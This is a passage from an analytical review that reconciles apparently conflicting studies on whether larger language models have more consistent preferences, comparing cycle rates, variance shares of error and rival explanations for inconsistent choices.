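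Given these sources of disagreement, most of the seemingly conflicting findings about larger models are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycle rates fall in larger models, while Hägele and colleagues found that error shares sometimes rise. Both findings are true, but they describe different quantities, and a single improvement in a model can produce both.

Suppose a small model slips on 20% of its preference questions. On an exam with two-option questions, it always gives the same wrong answer to half the questions and slips on 20% of the rest. A larger model slips on 5% of both kinds of question and has no fixed mistakes. The figures below follow from the formulas for the cycle rate and the Brier score.

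| Measure | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Preference cycle rate | 16% | 5% |
| Chance that two exam runs disagree | 16% | 10% |
| Share of exam error from variance | 13% | 95% |

The larger model is more consistent by the first two measures but much less consistent by the third. Mistakes that recur every time fell proportionally more than occasional slips did, so slips make up nearly all of the larger model's remaining errors.

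The figures from Hägele and colleagues and from the reanalysis by Graham and colleagues are also both correct, and they conflict only when someone leaves out that the earlier result is a share of the remaining error. Graham and colleagues summarize the earlier paper as claiming that coherence declines as models get larger. Their reanalysis contradicts that claim if it is about how reliably models repeat their answers, but not if it is about how much of the remaining error comes from inconsistency.

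The measurements of Mazeika and colleagues and those of Ajayi and colleagues are compatible, even though the second team tested the first team's claim and rejected it. A model can have few cycles on a fixed list of options and still produce curves that dip when someone improves one option step by step, as on a ladder. The two teams also agree that choices are predictable. After a correction for multiple tests, the step on the ladder helped predict held-out choices for about 95% of ladders.

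Their general conclusions do conflict, since one is that orderly preferences are linked to scale and the other is that they aren't. But the ladder experiment can't show which is right, because its main score is higher for flat curves and nobody has published cycle rates for the same 16 configurations. It shows that the 2025 trend may not extend to improved versions of the options, but it doesn't show that the trend was wrong.

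Two results can directly contradict each other only if they use the same criterion, and Wang and colleagues come closest to contradicting Mazeika and colleagues in this way. They found no significant trend on occupational tasks after dropping the strongly position-biased models, but too few models remained to rule out a trend. If the cycle rate stayed flat across a much larger sample of models with little position bias, that would contradict Mazeika and colleagues, at least for that kind of task.

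The water survey fits the same trend on a simpler criterion, whether a model's votes respond to price. Alexander and Kling found that this depended on the model's generation and size, not its developer. The newest models did best, but six models from two companies are too few to separate the effect of size from that of age.

Mazeika and colleagues and Chawla and colleagues disagree about why models choose inconsistently, not about scale. The first team explains inconsistent choices as noise around one ranking, and the second as a mixture of several rankings. These explanations compete for the same model and options. The published results don't show which is right, because the test of a single ranking assumed equal noise for every option and the teams studied different models and options. Researchers could fit both explanations to the same answers, giving the single ranking a separate variance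 for each option, and see which predicts held-out choices better. If the mixture still predicted better on questions without a right answer, a low cycle rate would be weaker evidence that a model has one set of preferences.
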